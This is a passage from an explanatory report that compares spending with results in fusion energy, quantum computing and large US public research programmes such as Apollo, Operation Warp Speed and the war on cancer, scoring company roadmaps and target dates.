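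The members supply most of ITER's parts themselves instead of paying cash, so that each country's industry gains experience. This makes the project harder to manage, because parts from different continents have to fit together with millimetre precision. Sections of the steel vacuum vessel arrived from South Korea with edges too uneven for the planned welding. Engineers also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield. Workers had already lowered one vessel section into the assembly pit and had to lift it out for repair. The French nuclear regulator withheld permission to continue assembly in 2022, and the pandemic slowed the factories.

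More money would not have prevented most of these delays. The vessel's nine sections all have to go into a single pit, so they are assembled largely one after another, and a fault in one delays the rest. A single manufacturer answerable to a single customer might have done better, but it might also have struggled to raise €20 billion.

ITER is less generously funded than its total suggests. Spreading €20 billion over the 28 years from 2006 to 2034 gives about €0.7 billion a year. Logic III called for an average of $740 million a year in 1978 dollars, or about $3.7 billion today. ITER shows that a large budget does not guarantee speed, but it does not test what fusion research could do at the rate of spending the 1976 planners had in mind.

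### The ignition shot

The first controlled fusion experiment to pass scientific breakeven took place at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser facility in California that cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009. It was built mainly to help the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. Its managers planned to reach ignition by the autumn of 2012 but failed. Its scientific gain reached about 0.7 by August 2021 and 1.5 on December 5, 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

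The lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush a fuel capsule inside it. On Wurzel and Hsu's representative figures, only about 0.6% of the laser energy, or roughly 12 kilojoules of the 2 megajoules, reaches the hot spot at the centre of the capsule. The hot spot therefore has to start fusion in the colder fuel around it before the shot can release more energy than the lasers delivered.

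Between 2012 and 2022 the building and its lasers stayed largely the same. Researchers made the capsules smoother, changed their thickness, made the implosion more symmetrical and got slightly more energy out of the lasers. Once the expensive part was finished, progress depended on better understanding, although the work still needed steady funding for thousands of experiments.

In April 2025 NIF reached a gain of 4.13, and by then eight shots had passed breakeven. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so the 2022 shot released about 1% as much energy as the facility took from the grid, and the 2025 shot about 3%, before any loss in turning heat into electricity. Newer lasers could be more than ten times as efficient. With lasers that turn 10% of their electricity into light and turbines that are 40% efficient, by the formula above, a plant with a gain of 100 would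 have about three units of electricity to sell for each one it used. The plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day.

### What better magnets let money buy

The plasma pressure a tokamak can hold rises roughly with the square of its magnetic field strength. At a given temperature, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore give about 16 times as much power from the same volume.

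ITER's designers could not use this fully. Its magnets are made of niobium–tin, which conducts electricity without resistance only when it is extremely cold and not in very strong fields. Copper magnets can reach high fields for short pulses but waste enormous amounts of electricity. So the designers made ITER big, which also made it expensive and slow to build.

In 1986 and 1987, physicists who were not working on fusion discovered materials that stay superconducting at much higher temperatures and in much stronger magnetic fields than earlier superconductors. The materials are brittle, and manufacturers took about two decades to turn them into long, strong tape that engineers could wind into magnets. In September 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a large magnet made from this tape at 20 tesla. CFS is using the same technology in SPARC,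 a tokamak it is building near Boston.

| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Field at the centre of the plasma | 5.3 tesla | 12.2 tesla |
| Radius of the ring | 6.2 metres | 1.85 metres |
| Density, nuclei per cubic metre | 1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Confinement time | 3.7 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| Projected triple product | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| Target gain | 10 | 2 |

Wurzel and Hsu project nearly the same triple product for SPARC and ITER, although SPARC has only about one-fortieth of ITER's plasma volume. CFS has raised about $3 billion, a small fraction of ITER's cost. The compact, high-field tokamak was idea-limited in the 1980s, because nobody could buy the wire for it at any price, but it has since become largely input-limited.

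The magnets do not remove the other risks. A smaller machine that produces the same power has to carry more heat and more neutrons through each square metre of wall. SPARC's projections also rely on rules for heat loss derived from the public tokamaks of the 1980s and 1990s, so the private company benefits from physics that the 1976 planners lacked. A gain of 2 is also too low for a power plant, which would generate only 0.6 units of electricity for each unit it used, on the efficiencies assumed earlier.

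### The private boom

Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July, according to the 2026 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, which represents them (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). That was 70% more than the year before (Physics World, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026) and brought the total over six years of surveys to $14.24 billion. The association surveyed 56 companies, up from 23 in 2021 (Nuclear Industry Association, *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*, 2026).

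In 1978 prices, $4.48 billion is nearly $900 million, slightly more than Logic II's busiest year. But the 1976 planners meant to narrow their options as results came in, while the companies are all pursuing their own designs. About half use magnets, a fifth use inertial fusion and most of the others use hybrids or something else. In an earlier survey, the companies said they needed a combined $77 billion more to build their first pilot plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. The median company asked for $700 million. The association expects mergers and failures, so the industry may need much less.

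Three of the better-known companies have given dates that can be checked:

| Company | Promise | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFS | In 2021: SPARC produces more fusion energy than its heating uses by 2025 | Missed; now planned for 2027 |
| CFS | A power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s | Open |
| Helion | In 2021: its seventh prototype, Polaris, demonstrates net electricity in 2024 | Missed |
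| Helion | In 2023: a plant supplies Microsoft with electricity from 2028 | Open |
| General Fusion | In 2021: a demonstration machine in England operates in 2025 | Missed; never built |
| General Fusion | In 2023: conditions equivalent to breakeven in a smaller machine by 2026 | Not reached by June 2026 |

No fusion company had reached breakeven when The Next Web published *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* in June 2026, which is the evidence for the last row. Fusion companies had missed every target date that had passed, and most of the self-driving forecasts were missed too. CFS's delay of about two years is modest for a first-of-its-kind machine, and unlike the others, CFS is following a route that public laboratories had already explored. Its promise is also easier to judge, because the test is whether SPARC produces more fusion energy than its heating supplies.

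Most of the other companies are much further from the physics they need. Wurzel and Hsu list peer-reviewed results for several of them. The best triple product among these comes from Tokamak Energy, a British company, whose ST40 tokamak reached 6.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. TFTR had reached about 125 times that value in 1995. These companies accept a harder physics problem because they expect their plants to be simpler and cheaper if they solve it. Helion, for example, plans to recover electricity directly from its plasma through the magnets, which would let it run a plant at a lower gain.

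General Fusion illustrates how hard the physics can be. It plans to heat a plasma by squeezing it mechanically, and in a 2018 experiment it used explosives to do this. The plasma's density rose nearly 200-fold at peak compression. But the squeeze took 139 millionths of a second, and the electrons lost their heat in about 50. The nuclei warmed by only about 5% and stayed far below fusion temperatures. Money will help only if the company can find a design that compresses the plasma faster or makes it hold heat longer.

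The association's survey found that 71% of companies expect a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid by the 2030s. Companies that are raising money have good reason to say so, and the survey lists funding as the main short-term challenge. The longer-term challenges it lists are materials that can survive the neutrons, power efficiency and the supply of tritium. The 1976 plan was also mostly about engineering, which made up 17 of its 21 areas of work. The other four were mainly physics.

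Tritium may become an obstacle even if SPARC works as planned. It hardly exists in nature, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A plant that supplies a gigawatt of electricity would burn more than 100 kilograms a year, while the world's civilian stock is about 30 kilograms. Every plant would therefore have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. No one has run a system that does this at the scale a power plant needs.

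## Quantum computing: rising investment and stated hardware milestones

Researchers can judge progress in quantum computing by the error rate of its parts, much as fusion researchers compare their best triple product with the one a power plant needs. No quantum computer has yet done commercially valuable work that an ordinary computer could not, but venture investment reached a record in 2025, and the leading companies publish roadmaps with target dates for hardware milestones.

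### Physical and logical qubits

An ordinary computer uses bits, which are either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A full description of 50 qubits can take about a thousand trillion numbers, so an ordinary computer struggles to simulate them. But each run of a quantum program returns only one result, so programmers have to make the right answers come up more often than the wrong ones, and often have to run the program millions of times.

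A physical qubit is a device, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom. Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb it. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024), the best large processors make about one error in every 1,000 two-qubit operations, while many applications need fewer than one in 10 billion. At one error per 1,000, a program of 7,500 operations finishes without an error about once in 1,800 runs. With enough runs, researchers can still estimate the right answer, but error-free runs become exponentially rarer as programs get longer.

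A logical qubit spreads one qubit's information over many physical qubits so that the computer can find and fix errors. Extra qubits repeatedly check whether their neighbours are consistent with one another, without revealing the data. An ordinary computer, the decoder, works out from these checks which qubits probably failed. Engineers can't keep copies and take a majority vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and directly measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

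Physicists invented quantum error correction in 1995. A year later they proved the threshold theorem, under which a quantum computation can in principle be as long and as reliable as its designers like if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold. Error correction is the central problem because, without it, better qubits allow only somewhat longer programs.

### When extra qubits help

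The surface code, the best-studied method of error correction, places qubits on a square grid where each one interacts only with its nearest neighbours. A patch's size is its code distance, d, and it uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If p is the physical error rate and p_thr the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between 0.5% and 1.14% per operation, depending on the assumptions. Suppose it is 1%, and that the constant in front of the formula is 3%. The logical error rate per round of checks is then:

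| Code distance | Physical qubits | p = 1.2% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 4.3% | 0.75% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 49 | 5.2% | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 97 | 6.2% | 0.19% | 0.0003% |

A company whose physical qubits have a 1.2% error rate makes its logical qubit worse by adding more of them, because they introduce errors faster than the decoder can correct them. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, each increase of two in the code distance halves the logical error rate, and at 0.1%, each increase reduces it to a tenth.

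Error correction still takes many qubits when the error rate is just below the threshold. To reach one error in 10 billion rounds, the company needs about 6,500 physical qubits per logical qubit at an error rate of 0.5%, but 577 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore reduces the number of qubits needed by more than nine-tenths.

The formula is approximate but fairly accurate. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) simulates surface codes at a physical error rate of 0.5% and finds a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8%. The distance-17 code had about 15 times fewer logical errors than the distance-3 code. With a threshold of 0.75%, the formula predicts 17 times fewer.

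### Willow and the results since

*Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) noted that some experiments already had error rates below the surface code's threshold. It took another 14 years to get about 100 qubits working together at error rates that low.

In December 2024, Google published results from Willow, a 105-qubit chip, showing that larger error-correcting patches had lower logical error rates. It compared nine patches of distance 3, four of distance 5 and one of distance 7. Each increase of two in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, down to 0.143% per round at distance 7. The logical qubit kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. But a round takes about a millionth of a second, so the logical qubit still failed, on average, in less than a thousandth of a second.

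If the factor of 2.14 held at every size, Google would need distance 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits, to reach one error in 10 billion. It may not hold, because when Google tested a simpler code that protects against one type of error at a time, the improvement stopped at about one error in 10 billion. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and Google did not know why. An earlier chip had a different type of burst every ten seconds, which Google attributes to high-energy impacts and largely fixed by redesigning a component. The new bursts may be just as fixable, but nobody can estimate the cost of a fix before finding the cause.

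Willow's logical qubit only stored information. The surface code also can't directly carry out every operation a program needs, so the computer has to prepare special "magic states" and use them up. In October 2026, Google showed a way to make them with fewer resources. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google used 54 of Willow's qubits and cut the errors in these states about 40-fold. *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (Exame, 2026) reports that the figure applies only to this step and that Google kept only 8% of its attempts.

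In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced one of the largest demonstrations of computing with logical qubits. They ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, with an effective error rate one-tenth of the physical rate, according to IBM (2026). IBM calls this error correction, but the release mainly describes detecting errors, which takes far fewer physical qubits. A computer that can only detect errors has to discard the runs that contain them, so the method becomes impractical for long programs.

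Other results from 2026 show how uneven the hardware is. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) found that the average component on one IBM chip was good enough for larger patches to help, but a few poor qubits cancelled much of the benefit. The researchers had to work around up to three of them in a single distance-5 patch. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reported three kinds of logical operation at distance 3. Its simulations show clear gains from larger patches only when physical errors are half as frequent as they are now.

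Adding good qubits is also difficult because most designs need a separate wire for each qubit, and each wire carries heat into a chamber kept close to absolute zero, according to Herald Business' *The wires, not the qubits, were holding quantum computers back*. In July 2026 IBM agreed to buy HRL Laboratories, which had moved the control electronics inside the chamber and linked them to the qubits with a ribbon cable that lets in very little heat.

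### Three totals for the same year

Counts of quantum investment vary as widely as those for self-driving. For 2025 there are three main figures:

| Source | Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | $3.9 billion in 125 deals | Venture capital in quantum computing |
| QED-C | $4.9 billion | Venture capital in all quantum start-ups |
| McKinsey | $12.6 billion | All investment in quantum technology start-ups, including money from stock markets |

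The first figure, the highest annual total on record, is from *Bit by Qubit* (2026) by PitchBook, a financial data company. It is the most useful here because PitchBook says exactly what it includes. The second is from the Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an industry group, as quoted in SQ Magazine's *Quantum Computing Statistics*.

McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* also uses PitchBook's data, so its larger total must come mostly from a wider definition. One analyst's commentary, *McKinsey Quantum Monitor 2026* (2026), questions that total, and a summary of the commentary on quantum.security mentions possible double counting. All three totals leave out what Google and IBM spend on their own programmes, just as the self-driving totals left out Google's early funding of Waymo.

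The timing of the investment is clearer than the amount. McKinsey (2026) estimates that private investment was about $0.2 billion in 2019 and $2.1 billion in 2021, stayed between $1 billion and $2 billion through 2024, and then jumped to $12.3 billion. The jump followed Google's Willow chip, which the company had funded itself. As with Waymo's largest funding rounds, much of the money probably came in response to the progress and so can't have caused it. The ten largest deals accounted for about 60% of the money, according to McKinsey.

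Governments have promised much more than private investors have. QED-C puts total public commitments at $56.7 billion, up more than $12.7 billion in a year. Yearly totals vary widely because one announcement can cover many years of spending. McKinsey's *Quantum technology investment hits a ‘magic moment’* counts $11.4 billion in announcements in 2023 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Britain, Germany and South Korea announced $8.8 billion of the 2023 total.

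### The roadmaps, scored

| Company and year of promise | Milestone | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020 | A chip with 127 qubits | 2021 | Met |
| IBM, 2020 | A chip with 433 qubits | 2022 | Met |
| IBM, 2020 | A chip with 1,121 qubits | 2023 | Met |
| IBM, 2022 | More than 4,000 qubits across linked chips | 2025 | Dropped |
| IBM, 2025 | Loon, a test chip with links between distant qubits | 2025 | Met |
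| IBM, 2025 | "Quantum advantage", a task beyond ordinary computers | 2026 | Claimed in July 2026, on a task with no practical use |
| IBM, 2025 | Kookaburra, a module that stores and processes logical qubits | 2026 | Not shown by mid-October |
| IBM, 2025 | Starling: 200 logical qubits running 100 million operations | 2029 | Open; IBM says it is on course |
| Google, 2017 | Beat a supercomputer at some task | 2017 | Claimed in 2019 |
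| Google, 2021 | A useful error-corrected computer | 2029 | Open |
| IonQ, 2020 | 64 "algorithmic qubits" | 2025 | Met, on a benchmark IonQ designed |
| PsiQuantum, 2024 | A large error-corrected computer in Brisbane | End of 2027 | Open |

IBM kept its early promises, unlike most companies that gave dates for driverless cars or fusion. But those promises were for qubit counts, which a company can largely deliver by building bigger chips. IBM's 1,121-qubit chip performed about as well as its 433-qubit predecessor. On the day it unveiled that chip, IBM also introduced Heron, which had 133 better qubits, and it built its next systems around Heron. By September 2026, IBM was saying that what matters most about a quantum computer "isn’t the number of qubits", according to ITPro's *This new system will help you do more quantum computing, faster*.

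IBM's newer milestones specify how long a program its machines can run, which makes them harder to meet without real progress. IBM's Nighthawk chip met its 2026 target of 7,500 operations, using 120 qubits. The larger machines depend on linking chips. IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026) reports that the links transfer a quantum state with 99.3% fidelity, short of the 99.9% target, so their error is about seven times the target level.

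Kookaburra is the most important test for 2026, because Starling depends on modules like it. IBM (2025) said Kookaburra would be its first processor to combine memory with logic. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* reported in October that IBM would probably present it at a conference in November. If IBM shows a module that stores logical qubits but can't compute on them reliably, it will have delivered only the memory, which is the easier part.

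### How better algorithms moved the goal

RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a number about 617 digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a quantum computer find them efficiently. Researchers have since estimated how large that computer would have to be:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
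|---|---|---|
| Around 2010 | About 1 billion | – |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |

The 2019 estimate comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) keeps the same assumptions about hardware, including one error per 1,000 operations. The estimated number of qubits required therefore fell more than 20-fold, closer to what existing machines have, without assuming better hardware.

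Three ideas account for most of the reduction. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number needed at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed that the computer could work with approximate results and far fewer qubits. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, and Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion. He also stored idle logical qubits in a denser code, which uses 430 physical qubits for each one instead of 1,352, and used the magic-state method that Google later demonstrated on Willow. His design has 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage and 131 in ordinary storage. Including the area that does the computing, it needs 897,864 physical qubits.

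Part of the reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. The 2019 design used 160 million qubit-hours and Gidney's uses about 107 million, so the total work fell by only a third while the machine became 22 times smaller. This is still an advance, since a machine of 900,000 qubits is far easier to build than one of 20 million, but running for five days leaves more time for rare bursts of errors. Gidney's design needs a logical error rate of about one in 10¹⁵ per round, 100,000 times below the floor Google found in its tests.

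Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about hardware. Nine months later, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) achieved that reduction in *The Pinnacle Architecture* by assuming different hardware. Their design uses codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware, but each physical qubit has to connect to ten others, some of them far away. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a chip like this could be harder to build well than a larger one with simple connections. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an even denser code, which exists in simulation and holds 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, not counting the qubits that check for errors.

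The estimates also help to judge the roadmaps. Gidney's method repeats a run of about 700 million Toffoli gates nine times, on roughly 1,400 logical qubits. Starling would have about a seventh of both. IBM plans a successor, Blue Jay, for 2033 or later, with 2,000 logical qubits and 1 billion operations, which on paper is about enough for one run. (Companies count operations differently, so the comparison is rough.)

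Money contributed to these advances, since Google employs Gidney. But nobody could have commissioned them, and the method that removed the 2,048-qubit minimum came from outside the hardware companies. A forecast based only on investment and qubits per chip would have missed half of the progress.

### Is there useful work to do?

Optimists' strongest case is in chemistry and materials. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, and the computing resources an ordinary computer needs to simulate one exactly can grow exponentially with the number of strongly interacting electrons. A quantum computer can represent those interactions directly, so even a few hundred good logical qubits might help to design a catalyst or a battery. Early experiments point in that direction. IBM and Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated real magnetic materials and got results consistent with neutron experiments. The field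 may also have passed its biggest obstacle, since larger patches of qubits used to add errors and now reduce them.

Sceptics reply that the machines have yet to beat ordinary computers at anything a customer wants. The July 2026 result was a sampling task that researchers chose because it is hard to simulate. Better methods for ordinary computers can also overturn such claims. In 2019 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task its chip did in 200 seconds, and in 2021 researchers in Beijing completed the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics chips. The 2026 experiment is less open to one objection because its design lets researchers check how accurately the quantum computer ran, but it can't rule out a better method for ordinary computers.

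Some of the most impressive-sounding figures don't compare quantum computers with ordinary ones. The German energy company E.ON reported a 15-fold speed-up in work on power grids, but according to IBM (2026), that was relative to an older IBM quantum processor.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for searching and optimisation, where many known quantum methods offer only a quadratic speed-up, cutting a job of N steps to about √N. Gidney's design completes a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, or 40,000 a second. If each step of a job needs 1,000 of these gates, the quantum computer does 40 steps a second, while a graphics chip does 100 trillion. The quantum computer is then faster only on jobs that would take both machines more than about 2,000 years. If it ran ten times faster, the break-even job would still take 20 years.

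This argument doesn't apply to chemistry or factoring, where the quantum advantage grows much faster with the size of the problem. But factoring, the best-understood use of a large quantum computer, may have lost most of its commercial value by the time somebody builds one. A draft American government plan, which Gidney supports, would phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and ban it after 2035. In chemistry, quantum computers have to beat approximate classical methods that are good enough for many molecules.

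### Who pays before the machines are useful

Quantum computing brought in $1.4 billion of revenue in 2025, according to QED-C's *Expansion of funding, workforce and commercial engagement* (2026). That is small compared with the investment, and much of the revenue probably came from governments, laboratories and companies that want to learn how to use the machines.

Governments have a reason to fund quantum computing even if businesses never do. The first state to build a code-breaking machine could read messages it had already intercepted from other countries, and a state that falls behind would want to know how close its rivals are. Public funding can therefore continue after companies miss their commercial target dates.

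Private investors can also profit before quantum computers do useful work, by selling their shares. In 2025 the listed company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, a British start-up, for $1.1 billion, and Xanadu announced plans to list on the stock market. Such deals let early investors gain from technical progress and other people's expectations, while leaving the risk with later shareholders, who need the companies to earn revenue eventually.

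McKinsey projects that quantum computing will be worth $43 billion to $71 billion a year by 2035. To reach that range from $1.4 billion in 2025, revenue would have to grow by 41 to 48% a year for ten years. The wider quantum industry grew by 30% in 2025.

According to Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, IBM aims to demonstrate an impact on industry by 2028, provided that companies and researchers collaborate. IBM's customers can judge that impact for themselves, which they can't do with a qubit count. Vellante thinks such an impact is still years away.

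## Public programmes that spent heavily, and what the money bought

Most target dates in quantum computing have not yet arrived. Five US-led public programmes have finished or run long enough to judge. Each spent heavily on a goal its backers had stated in advance.

| Programme | Cost at the time | Date set | Result | Known at the start | Bought in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | 1944, on the first estimate | First test in July 1945 | Uranium nuclei split and release energy | Two bomb fuels |
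| Apollo | $19 billion to $28 billion | End of 1969 | Landing in July 1969 | Rockets could put people into space | Rocket, spacecraft and lander |
| Human Genome Project | About $3 billion | 2005 | 92% of the sequence in April 2003 | How to read short stretches of DNA | Work at 20 centres in six countries |
| Operation Warp Speed | $13 billion by the end of 2020 | First doses by January 2021 | First doses in December 2020 | Which protein to target | Six vaccines, and factories to make them |
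| War on cancer | About $90 billion in four decades | 1976, in its boosters' hopes | No general cure; death rate falling since 1991 | Little about how cells become cancerous | Research grants, drug trials and cancer centres |

Apollo's cost depends on what one includes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reports that NASA told Congress in 1973 that the cost was $25.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion.

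### The bomb and the Moon landing

When President Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942, physicists knew that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it and releases more neutrons, but nobody had yet made the reaction sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's team did so in Chicago that December, and Roosevelt gave final approval the same month.

After that, the main obstacle was making enough fuel. Nobody was sure which production method would work at scale, so the army paid for two, enriching uranium in Tennessee and making plutonium in Washington state. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from a reactor would start to react too early in the simple bomb they had planned, which fired one piece of fuel into another. They had to develop a much harder design that squeezes a plutonium core with explosives. If it had failed, they would still have had the uranium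 bomb, for which the simple design worked.

The Manhattan Project was mostly about building something that physics allowed, but it included at least one problem that nobody knew how to solve when funding began. It cost about 15 times its first estimate of $148 million. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. The work would probably have gone more slowly if the department had had to justify each increase.

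Apollo required fewer discoveries. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, a Soviet cosmonaut had already orbited the Earth, and engineers understood the physics of getting to the Moon. Contractors developed the Saturn V rocket, the command module and the lunar lander at the same time, but some steps still had to happen in order. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months while it redesigned the cabin, although it kept testing rockets without people on board.

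NASA's Artemis programme is now trying to return people to the Moon with less money than Apollo had. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, against a projected $105 billion for Artemis. Apollo landed people just over eight years after Kennedy's speech. Artemis began in 2017 and has not landed anyone after almost nine years. The two programmes have different aims and safety standards, so the comparison is imperfect, but few others come as close to showing the same project on two budgets. Artemis has been slower even though Apollo had already shown that a landing was possible.

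### The genome and the vaccines

Governments paid for a huge amount of routine laboratory work in the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a history by the US genome research institute, attributes the early finish partly to a deliberate effort to develop better technology. At 1990 speeds, the work would have taken far too long. The project used one basic method of reading DNA throughout, but a series of inventions made it much faster, and by the late 1990s automated machines were doing work that had needed a great deal of skilled labour. Competition also helped, as the public project brought its own dates forward after the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome within about three years.

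The project also met its date partly because its leaders accepted 92% of the genome as "essentially complete". Most of the rest was repetitive stretches that the method couldn't piece together, however many machines ran it. Another group filled the last gaps in March 2022, 19 years later, using newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. Someone judging progress by the share of the genome completed would have expected the last 8% to take about a year.

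Operation Warp Speed is the best example of money removing delays. Vaccine companies normally wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and build production lines late. Two companies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that this is partly to limit their financial risk (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). So some steps in a normal vaccine programme wait for others only because nobody wants to pay for a factory that might make a useless product. Because the American government took on much of that risk, companies overlapped their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

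Other steps had to happen in sequence. The first two vaccines required two doses three or four weeks apart, and the efficacy analyses covered people monitored for about two months after the second, so it took nearly three months to get usable evidence from a volunteer's first injection, whatever the budget. The companies also tested safety in small groups before starting their largest trials. Production also fell behind. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million the programme aimed for, and some were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally arrived within a week.

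Warp Speed's $13 billion helped produce a vaccine in under a year, but the programme built on earlier research. Scientists had spent years learning how to deliver messenger RNA, the genetic instructions in the first two vaccines, without provoking a damaging reaction. Work on earlier coronaviruses had identified the spike protein as the target and shown how to hold it in a useful shape. Pfizer, whose vaccine regulators authorised first, paid for its own development, and its contract with Warp Speed was to sell doses. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, with plenty of public money, and still don't have one. Paying for many steps at once, as Warp Speed did, would have helped much less with HIV, because nobody knows which steps lead to a vaccine.

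### The war on cancer

In 1971 President Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, and he signed the National Cancer Act that December. The most optimistic boosters promised a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). Vincent DeVita, who later directed the National Cancer Institute (NCI), wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991) that the 1976 hope "was too optimistic, and everyone knew that".

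Some scientists had objected to the war on cancer beforehand. Cook (2010), in *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer*, quotes the cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman, who compared an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, predicted "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity".

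Arthur Upton, who ran the National Cancer Institute from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why cancer research had not succeeded as the atomic bomb and Moon landing projects had. He said those were engineering efforts, in which the science was advanced enough for planners to schedule the whole mission in detail, whereas cancer researchers couldn't predict what research they would need. He was right about cancer, but the bomb project was less predictable than he suggested. Its planners underestimated the cost by a factor of 15 and had to replace a failed design halfway through.

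The NCI's yearly budget grew from nearly $200 million to nearly $2 billion in the first twenty years, about a threefold increase after inflation. For a long while the results looked poor. Bailar (1997) calculated in *Cancer Undefeated* that the cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970. He had argued since 1986 that the country was losing the war on cancer.

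Bailar's figures were accurate, but the trend was already changing. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, averting 4.8 million deaths. Someone judging the programme after 23 years would have concluded that it had failed, although cancer had become much less deadly after 50.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in cancer deaths the money bought. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the fall largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Much of the decline in smoking came from taxes, warnings and bans, which did not depend on the search for a cure. The research budget deserves more credit for better treatment, but its effects came slowly. Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who had chaired the NCI's advisory board, recalled fears that the institute would waste the money on hit-or-miss drug trials.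 Instead, it spent most of the money studying how cells grow, divide and turn cancerous. It treated cancer as a problem limited by ideas rather than money, which was probably the right decision but also ruled out a cure by 1976.

### When the government is the customer

A programme can have ample money and feasible engineering and still disappoint because nobody wants to buy the result. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo. From 1975 to 1980, the energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average, but observers generally regard it as less successful.

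The Congressional Research Service points to two differences between energy research and the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including diverse supplies, commercial viability and less pollution, while Apollo had one. The government was also the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to be cheap. New energy technology had to compete with oil, and some of it lost its market when oil prices fell in the 1980s. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986, partly because of the fall in oil prices.

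Robotaxis are closer to energy than to Apollo in this respect, because passengers have to be willing to pay what a ride costs.

### The research equation

Economists describe the relationship between research effort and discovery with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford University, introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- L is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
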